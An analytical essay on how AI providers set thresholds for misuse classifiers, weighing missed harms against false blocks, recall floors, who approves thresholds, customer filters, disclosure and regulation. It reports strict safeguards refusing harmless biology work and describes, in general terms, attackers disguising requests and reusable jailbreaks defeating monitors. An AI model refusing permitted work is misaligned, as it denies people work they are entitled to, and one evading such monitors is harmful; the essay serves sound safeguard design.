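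A provider that estimates a user's age may also mistake an adult for a child or a child for an adult. It can reduce the damage by averaging the cost of a harmful answer over the possible ages, weighted by their probability. Suppose a harmful answer about dieting costs $1,000 if the user is an adult and $10,000 if the user is a teenager. If there is a 20% chance that the user is under 18, the expected cost is $2,800. If a false block costs $1, the provider should block once the probability that the answer is harmful reaches about 1 in 2,800, compared with 1 in 1,000 for a known adult. A system that switched to teenage settings only when the chance of being under 18 passed 50% would apply the adult threshold to this user.

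Lowering the threshold helps little if the classifier doesn't recognise the harm. *YouthSafe* (2025) tested existing classifiers on risks to young users and found consistently low recall. Perspective API, a tool for detecting abusive comments, caught only 23% of the unsafe conversations. The classifiers also scored poorly on a measure that covers all thresholds, so changing the threshold would not have been enough.

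### A tiny chance of catastrophe

Suppose an epidemic would cost $10 trillion and a false block costs $1. The formula seems to require the provider to block any conversation with more than a 1 in 10 trillion chance of causing an epidemic. Nobody can show that the chance is that low even for a question about bread yeast, so a provider that followed the formula literally might have to block everything.

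H should be the average harm from a missed request, but that argument uses the worst possible harm. Most people who obtain dangerous information can't or won't carry out an attack. If 1 in 100,000 missed requests caused an epidemic that would not otherwise have happened, the average harm per missed request would be $100 million. If 1 conversation in 10 billion contained such a request, the average harm per conversation would be one cent. In the invented example, this gives a recall of only 49% and a false positive rate of 0.12%.

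This reply answers the argument for blocking everything, but it also shows how much the cost rule depends on two guesses, neither of which anyone can make to within a factor of ten. If both guesses are ten times too low, the average harm is $1 per conversation and the best recall is 93%. If both are a hundred times too low, the average harm is $100 and the provider should block half of all harmless conversations. A provider could therefore justify almost any threshold by choosing convenient estimates.

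### Lives lost to false blocks

Blocking can also cause deaths, for instance by delaying a vaccine or leaving a hospital's software open to attack. If one false block in a million does $10 million of damage, the average cost of a false block rises from $1 to $11. For the $10 million harm that occurs in 1 conversation in 100,000, the best false positive rate then falls from 51% to 22%, and recall falls from 99.9% to 98.7%. Including these losses more than halves the number of harmless conversations blocked, but the provider should still be strict.

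These losses fall mostly on specialists. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, found that models with stricter safeguards often refused harmless tasks such as designing cancer vaccines. Trusted access and better-trained models can both reduce these losses. LatchBio reports that in its tests, Grok 4.6 detected malicious biology work without refusing any harmless tasks.

In cybersecurity, the balance between benefit and risk has already changed as models have improved. OpenAI argued that broad dual-use access was beneficial because GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks on well-defended targets. Astra went further in one test, finding unknown flaws in a browser and building a working attack without expert guidance. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for Astra, even though defenders could also benefit from the new abilities.

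### How much a model adds

A provider prevents little harm by blocking an answer that anyone can find in a textbook, so H should include only the extra harm that the model makes possible. If a model contributes 1% of a $10 million harm, H is $100,000, and the optimal recall in the example falls from 99.9% to 93%.

Direct evidence that models help novices is limited. Marshall and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which novices attempted laboratory work relevant to virology. Access to models from mid-2025 produced no statistically significant improvement overall. But so many people in both groups failed to complete the work that the trial could easily have missed a real effect, and the group with access showed signs of improvement on some steps.

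Newer models know much more. Astra scored 56% on a virology troubleshooting test where experts averaged 22%. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says Sol beat every human expert on each of its four knowledge tests. High scores on written questions don't prove that a novice could do the laboratory work, but they make the mid-2025 result a weak reason to relax safeguards now.

Uncertainty about the model's contribution usually favours strictness. If there is a 90% chance that a model adds nothing and a 10% chance that it adds the full $10 million of harm, the expected harm is $1 million. At that level, the best recall is still about 99%, with a false positive rate of 23%. A provider would need fairly strong evidence that its model adds little before choosing a much higher threshold.

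### Users who move to another model

An attacker whose request is blocked may try a different model. In the BioTIER tests, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 risky prompts, and every open-weight model refused fewer than half of them. SecureBio estimates that the best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones, and concludes that strong safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive alternatives are freely available.

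That conclusion may go too far. BioTIER counts whether a model answers, but a wrong or vague answer from a weaker model may not help anyone build a weapon. A four-month delay could also help if it gives defenders time to prepare. Legitimate users can switch models too, which reduces society's loss from false blocks. If switching halved both the harm that a block prevents and the loss from a false block, their ratio would stay the same, and so would the best threshold. Strictness loses value only if attackers find substitutes more easily than legitimate users do. That seems plausible for a determined attacker, but less so for an impulsive one.

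The benefit of strict blocking also depends on other providers. When Marshall and colleagues combined the July versions of four leading closed models, at least one model answered about 60% of the risky prompts. Claude Opus 4.8 added nothing to that total, so an attacker with access to the other three could still get an answer despite its strictness. If the other three refused the same prompts, the attacker would have to rely on weaker models. A provider may therefore see little reason to be strict until its rivals are, even if everyone would be safer with strict blocking by all providers.

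### Recall floors for catastrophic harms

Because the costs and base rates of catastrophes are so uncertain, a provider might set a recall floor instead of trying to minimise expected cost. It might decide to catch at least 99% of requests for help with biological weapons, then choose the classifier and threshold that do so with the fewest false blocks. The table shows what different floors would require in the invented example, where 1 conversation in 100,000 is harmful.

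| Minimum recall | False positive rate | Cost of a missed harm that would justify this threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8.8% | about $150,000 |
| 99% | 25% | about $1.2 million |
| 99.9% | 54% | about $12 million |

If harmful conversations fell to 1 in 10 million, a provider minimising expected cost would raise its threshold, but a provider with a 99% floor would keep the same threshold and the same 25% false positive rate. Keeping them would make sense only if a missed harm cost about $120 million. The floor is wasteful if the harm really has become rarer, but it is safer if the provider has failed to notice the attacks.

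A recall floor also prevents commercial pressure from lowering recall below the minimum, because a product team that wants fewer false blocks has to improve the classifier, change the response or expand trusted access instead.

If attackers learn to disguise their requests so that the average harmful score falls from 3 to 2, a provider has to flag 63% of harmless requests to keep catching 99% of harmful ones. It would then probably do better to withdraw the dangerous capability from general use until it has a better classifier.

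A provider could also meet a floor without improving its classifier, by testing it on easy requests or by changing the policy so that difficult ones no longer count. A floor on average performance would also be weak protection, as the neglected theme in BioTIER shows. A floor for each major type of threat, tested with new attacks, would be harder to meet without improving the classifier. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends reporting results by type of biological risk, along with false positive rates on harmless prompts. It also says that developers should specify how their safeguards will become stricter as models give more help with biology.

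The right recall floor also depends on how many answers an attacker needs. If making a biological weapon took ten answers and the monitor caught each request independently 83.8% of the time, the attacker's chance of getting all ten would be about 1 in 80 million. But the requests are not independent, because a way of disguising one request will often work for others. If one disguise worked every time, the attacker could get all ten answers as easily as one. A recall floor for single messages therefore needs to be combined with tests of whether anyone can find a reusable attack.

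## Who sets the thresholds and what is published

A recall floor works only if someone can enforce it when a product team wants fewer false blocks. Review bodies, customers and governments also influence the provider's choice of threshold, and some of them apply standards unrelated to its revenue. The first premise of the cost argument, that the provider chooses the threshold that minimises its own costs, leaves out these influences.

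### Decisions inside the provider

OpenAI has described how it approved the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra. Staff wrote an internal report, the company's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on it, and OpenAI's leaders decided the safeguards were good enough for a public launch. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

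That standard doesn't mention lost customers, so as written it resembles a recall floor. But the company's own costs could still affect how much risk it accepts, because "sufficiently" is a matter of judgement, the advisory group only recommends, and the leaders who decide are also responsible for revenue.

OpenAI's launches in 2026 give mixed evidence. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested protections against cyberattacks. A company that considered only immediate sales would have avoided that delay. OpenAI was less cautious when it launched GPT-5.5 in April. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert work to find an attack that succeeded on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards and released the model,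 although the institute hadn't been able to check whether the final safeguards worked because the version OpenAI gave it had a configuration problem.

OpenAI also asks outsiders for advice. For GPT-5.5, it asked cybersecurity advisers where its safeguards might block legitimate defensive work. They recommended keeping many kinds of vulnerability research available to people working on their own systems, on open-source software or in a lab. For biology, OpenAI held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders, who helped it work out how future models might contribute to an attack. Such advice can make a company consider losses that don't appear in its accounts, but the company can ignore it.

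At Anthropic, tests of what a model can do help determine which safeguards it needs. Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two risk tiers for cyberattacks, but added blocks to the public version because the model was approaching the higher tier. Anthropic chose the width of the safety margin separately from the tier, and has attributed that decision only to "we". Anthropic asked experts inside and outside the company to comment when it rewrote the biology rules in August.

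These accounts are mostly about launches. A product team might ask for a higher threshold months later, when complaints have accumulated and public attention has faded. OpenAI's description of its launch process doesn't show who would have to approve such a change. For bans and other action against accounts, OpenAI says only that the thresholds vary between products and will continue to change.

The first premise is therefore too simple for the most dangerous subjects, where companies apply safety standards as well as commercial ones. It is more plausible for smaller adjustments that those standards allow.

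### Governments that test and object

Government testers can find weaknesses in a classifier, but they can't always make the provider fix them before launch. The UK institute broke GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing, and OpenAI still released the model after addressing the attacks the institute had reported. The US government had much more power over Claude Fable 5, because it could use export controls to restrict access until Anthropic trained a stricter classifier.

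Governments may also focus on missed harm and overlook false blocks. A tester whose job is to find attacks has little reason to count the programmers whose harmless work the new classifier interrupts. Officials may be blamed for a harm they failed to prevent, but rarely for a false block. Government influence can correct a provider's tendency to miss too much harm, or it can lead the provider to block too much.

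A shared standard for judging attacks might make government demands more predictable. Anthropic has proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Such a score would help officials decide whether a missed request was serious enough to act on, but they would still have to judge how many false blocks were acceptable to prevent it.

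### Filters that customers can adjust

Business customers can set some thresholds themselves. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI offer adjustable tools for common types of harmful content, such as harassment and sexual material. The table compares these tools with safeguards that customers can't simply switch off.

| Safeguard | What it rates | Default | Can the customer turn it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
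| Gemini API content filters | Probability of harm | Off for Gemini 2.5 and 3 | Yes |
| Microsoft's Azure content filters | Severity of the content | Blocks medium and high severity | Only with Microsoft's approval |
| OpenAI's moderation scores | Confidence that content breaks a rule | Blocks nothing | The customer chooses whether to use them |
| OpenAI's biology and cybersecurity monitors | Whether content falls into a listed threat | On | No, but vetted users can get looser limits |
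| Anthropic's classifiers on Fable | Harm in biology and cybersecurity | On | No, but vetted organisations can apply for Mythos |

In the Gemini API, which developers use to build products on Google's models, customers can block content with a low, medium or high probability of harm. They can't adjust some of Google's other protections, including those against content that endangers children. Microsoft's Azure filters cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Customers can make them stricter, or loosen them so that they block only high-severity content.

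The cost rule multiplies the probability of harm by its severity, so applying it requires estimates of both. Suppose a filter blocks anything with at least a 50% chance of being harmful. It blocks a message with a 60% chance of causing $1 of harm but passes one with a 1% chance of causing $100,000 of harm. The expected loss from the second message is more than 1,600 times as large. A filter based only on severity can make the opposite mistake, such as blocking a graphic passage in a history lesson that is very unlikely to hurt anyone.

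OpenAI's moderation tool scores text and images from 0 to 1 in several categories of harm and also gives a yes-or-no verdict. A developer can use the verdict or choose a threshold for each score. OpenAI warns that it updates the underlying model, so developers who set custom thresholds may need to recalibrate them. Without recalibration, an update can change the operating point even if the threshold stays the same.

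When a provider lets customers choose the threshold, the decision passes to companies that care mainly about answers that would embarrass them. Providers therefore have a good case for letting customers adjust filters for rude or sexual content while keeping control of safeguards against weapons.

Defaults matter because some customers never change them. If 90% of a service's traffic comes from developers who keep the original settings, the provider has effectively chosen the threshold for that traffic, even if it describes the filter as the customer's responsibility. A default of "off" can be reasonable if the model itself refuses most harmful requests, but it leaves one fewer safeguard when the model fails to refuse one.

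OpenAI lifts only some of its fixed safeguards for vetted users. It still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous kinds of help. For GPT-5, OpenAI directs developers who need fewer biology restrictions to a special access programme. It also warns that its criteria for restricting accounts may change as usage changes or new models appear.

### What providers publish

A reader needs both recall and the false positive rate, measured at the same threshold, to judge an operating point. The table shows what OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed about their safeguards between April and October 2026. None of these disclosures includes the threshold.

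| Disclosure | Evidence on missed harm | Evidence on false blocks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 (April) | Blocked all verified severe jailbreaks from outside test campaigns | No error rate for the monitor |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 launch (June) | Flagged 407 of 410 undisguised attempts | Safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions, rightly or wrongly |
| Anthropic, new Fable classifier (July) | Blocks one known technique in over 99% of cases | More false flags, with no figure |
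| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 (July) | Recall on hard cases in biology and cybersecurity | No error rate for the monitor |
| Anthropic, biology update (August) | Still "generally" triggers on harmful content | About 85% fewer fallbacks |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 (September) | Caught essentially all of an internal test set | Block rates on samples of defensive work |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (September) | Refused 82.9% of SecureBio's risky requests | Refused 4.7% of SecureBio's harmless requests |
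| Anthropic, self-assessment (October) | Flags 78% of conversations that a stronger classifier flags | 1% false positive rate |

OpenAI has become less open about false blocks in one respect. Its 2025 GPT-5 card gave both precision and recall for the biology monitor, while the GPT-5.6 card gave only recall. OpenAI also wrote in July that the reasoning part of its monitor performed about as well as GPT-5.5's, but this doesn't tell outsiders much because the GPT-5.5 card gave no recall figure for the monitor.

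Both companies also give descriptions or ratios where a rate would be more useful. Anthropic said it had tuned Fable's safeguards "conservatively". OpenAI reported a tenfold increase in blocking for GPT-5.6 Sol, which could come from catching more attacks, blocking more borderline requests, or both.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest pair of figures. After each answer, Anthropic's system prompts Claude to report whether the conversation involved a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involved and how urgently a person should review the conversation. At a 1% false positive rate, the system flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94% of those that most need review.

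The 78% is agreement with another classifier, so true recall could be lower. Suppose the stronger classifier finds 80% of all harmful conversations, and Claude misses everything the stronger one misses. True recall would then be 0.78 × 0.80, or about 62%. The 1% rate is much too high for automatic blocking. On a service with 10 million conversations a day, it would flag about 100,000 harmless ones. The rate is more acceptable here because the system assesses conversations after Claude has answered, and its priority scores help reviewers decide what to read first.

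There is less evidence about how Google, Meta and xAI operate the classifiers in their own services. Google's researchers have explained how they chose thresholds for probes on Gemini. Meta has published recall and false positive rates for its Llama Guard classifiers. Anyone can download these classifiers and test them at any threshold, but this doesn't show which threshold Meta uses in its own chatbot. In a 2025 model card for Grok 4.1, xAI reported how often its input filters missed restricted biology and chemistry requests, but not how often they flagged harmless ones.

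Changes after launch are especially easy to miss when the model's name stays the same, as with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic announced its main changes to Fable, so users at least knew when to expect different behaviour.

### Why hard tests don't measure live recall

Providers often build tests from difficult cases, so a classifier can have low recall on a test without missing a large share of real harmful requests.

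Suppose a classifier catches 98% of plain harmful requests and 60% of disguised ones. If 95% of live harmful requests are plain, it catches about 96% of all live harmful requests. In a test where half the harmful requests are disguised, it catches 79%. A provider could raise the published figure to 96% by adding plain harmful requests to the test, without making anyone safer.

Live recall can also be lower than the test result if attackers use methods missing from the test. OpenAI built its test for GPT-5.6 from invented examples, borderline cases in real traffic, and conversations its investigators wanted the system to catch. To test how often Fable blocks searches for software flaws, Anthropic used conversations its monitoring probes had picked out. Any disguised conversations the probes missed could not have entered that test.

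The self-assessment system offers direct evidence of this problem. Zhang and colleagues report that since June it has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. They don't say how many conversations were involved, so readers can't calculate the recall of those methods. Still, the finding shows that detecting no misuse with one method is weak evidence that there was none.

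OpenAI has also tried to estimate how often harmful answers occur in ordinary use. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model write its own version of the last answer in each, and labelled the results automatically. It estimated that 8.6 of every 100,000 answers would break its harassment policy if no other safeguard acted.

On a service that gives 10 million answers a day, that would be 860 harassing answers. A classifier with 80% recall would let 172 of them through, while one with 95% recall would let 43 through. OpenAI's published recall figures for the GPT-5.6 monitor cover biology and cybersecurity, so a reader can't do this calculation for harassment with actual figures.

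Even the 8.6 figure is uncertain. OpenAI warns that automatic labels can be imprecise, particularly for rare behaviour. The sample also includes only people who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. Someone planning serious harm might well opt out, which would affect estimates for weapons more than for insults.

### What secrecy protects

Publishing details of a classifier can help people evade it. OpenAI therefore released only a summary of its safeguards report for Astra and withheld information that attackers might use. Its own testers could read the internal safety policies and the model's reasoning, and OpenAI says this gave them a significant advantage in finding attacks.

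A provider has good reasons to keep secret the details that would most help an attacker. The exact wording of a policy could show an attacker how to make a forbidden request look permitted. Instant feedback on the classifier's verdicts would let them keep changing a request until it passed. Recall figures for each narrow topic could reveal the weakest part of the system.

Secrecy about overall error rates is harder to justify. An attacker who learns that a monitor catches 85% of cases in a difficult test still doesn't know which requests it misses. Even the threshold is of little use to someone who can't see the scores. But a low recall figure could attract attackers to the weakest provider, so each company has a reason to withhold its figures until its competitors publish theirs. A rule requiring all companies to publish would reduce the disadvantage of going first.

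Missed harm is also harder for outsiders to measure than false blocks. Anyone with an account can send a few hundred harmless questions and count how many the classifier blocks. To measure how much harm it misses, they would have to send dangerous requests, which could get them banned and might produce dangerous answers. A provider that publishes only a reduction in false blocks is reporting the side of the tradeoff that outsiders could have measured themselves.

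### Whether confidential audits would help

An auditor could examine sensitive evidence and publish only the general results. Providers can give outsiders this kind of access, as OpenAI did during testing of GPT-5.6. It let the UK institute see the exact policy wording, the safety monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts as they were made. Four private testing companies also saw the monitor's reasoning and received feedback on the verdicts.

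Besides looking for attacks, an auditor with access to logs could check that the threshold in use is the one the provider tested, measure false blocks on ordinary traffic, and run secret test requests before and after each update. It could also interview staff about who asked for a higher threshold and why.

The GPT-5.5 case shows why an auditor needs to test the system that customers will use. If the provider supplies the wrong configuration, even a careful audit can describe a system that nobody uses. The provider may also choose and pay the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid conclusions that could lose it the contract. An auditor who samples live traffic will still find very few missed harms, for the same reason that the provider does.

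The public also learns little about the tradeoff from a confidential verdict. According to Anthropic, US government researchers found both the old and the new safeguards on Fable 5 very strong, but that finding does not show whether the new ones were worth the extra false blocks.

An audit can establish whether a provider's figures are accurate, but how many scientists it is reasonable to interrupt to stop one dangerous request is a question of values that an audit can't settle. Confidential audits would therefore work best alongside published error rates. The auditor would confirm the figures, and the provider would keep the details of its weaknesses private.

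### What the rules require

The rules in force or agreed by December 2026 differ widely in what they require, and none of them makes every AI provider publish recall and a false positive rate.

| Rule | Who it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 15 | Online intermediaries, except most small companies | Public indicators of accuracy and the possible error rate of automated moderation |
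| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Companies that sign it | A confidential report on serious risks and safeguards, with no set error rates |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers of the most advanced models | Public safety frameworks and summaries of risk assessments, with no set error rates |
| White House accord | Six companies that agreed to the latest deadlines | Internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December 2026 |

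Article 15 comes closest to requiring companies to publish error rates, but lawmakers wrote it for services that carry or store other people's content, such as social networks. It clearly covers X, where Grok's images appeared. It is less clear how it applies to a stand-alone chatbot, because the act defines moderation as dealing with content that users provide, and a chatbot's answers come from the company's own model.

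The article also doesn't define "error rate". Suppose a platform automatically removes 100,000 posts, users appeal 2,000 of the removals, and the platform restores 500 posts. It could report an error rate of 0.5%. If 5,000 of the removals were mistakes that mostly went unappealed, the real share of wrong removals would be 5%. Neither figure would count the harmful posts that stayed up.

The EU code of practice helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable general-purpose models. Companies that sign this chapter send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's serious risks and the safeguards against them. They publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce those risks, and can leave out details that would weaken the safeguards if published. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety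 chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. The law covers dangers such as help with biological weapons, but not harassment or most cases of self-harm. Anthropic has written one compliance framework for both this law and the EU code.

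SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That makes a published recall figure more trustworthy, but a company can lower its legal risk by publishing fewer figures. The law lets developers remove information to protect trade secrets or public safety if they explain the removal and keep the full version for five years.

Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, in September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to appoint outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those standards could require auditors to check who may change a classifier's threshold and whether anyone measures recall afterwards. Without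 those checks, a company could meet the deadline without learning anything new about its classifiers.

### A minimum useful disclosure

A provider could publish enough to show the tradeoff without giving attackers its policy wording, its test requests or the topics it handles worst. The most useful disclosure would compare the old and new versions of a classifier on the same tests. Here is an invented example for a biology classifier on a service with 10 million conversations a day.

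| Item | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Period of use | March to August | From 1 September |
| Response to a flag | Fallback to a weaker model | Fallback to a weaker model |
| Policy line | Current rules | Unchanged |
| Recall on 500 plain harmful requests | 98% | 98% |
| Recall on 500 disguised requests from outside testers | 84% | 79% |
| False positive rate on 100,000 ordinary conversations | 0.30% | 0.05% |
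| False positive rate on 1,000 harmless questions from biologists | 22% | 9% |
| Share of live conversations flagged | 0.31% | 0.06% |
| Precision, from a review of 1,000 live flags | 3% | 16% |
| Who approved the threshold | Head of safeguards | Head of safeguards, at the product team's request |
| Who checked the figures | Nobody outside the company | Outside auditor, using the live system |

The new version cut false positives by 83%, but the table shows that it also let through 25 more of the 500 disguised requests. The separate row for biologists shows that they still meet far more false blocks than other users. If this provider announced only the 83% reduction, readers would not learn either fact.

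A reader can also estimate whether the change was worthwhile. False blocks fall from about 30,000 a day to about 5,000. Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, which fits the flag rates and precision in the table, and a tenth of the harmful ones are disguised. That makes 100 disguised attempts a day, of which the new version misses 21 instead of 16. The provider avoids 25,000 false blocks a day but misses five more harmful conversations, so the change is worthwhile only if a missed harm is less than 5,000 times as bad as a false block.

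Readers who disagreed with that ratio, or with the assumed share of attackers who use disguises, could repeat the calculation with their own numbers. If the provider had also changed what its policy prohibits, it would need to report recall under both the old and new rules.
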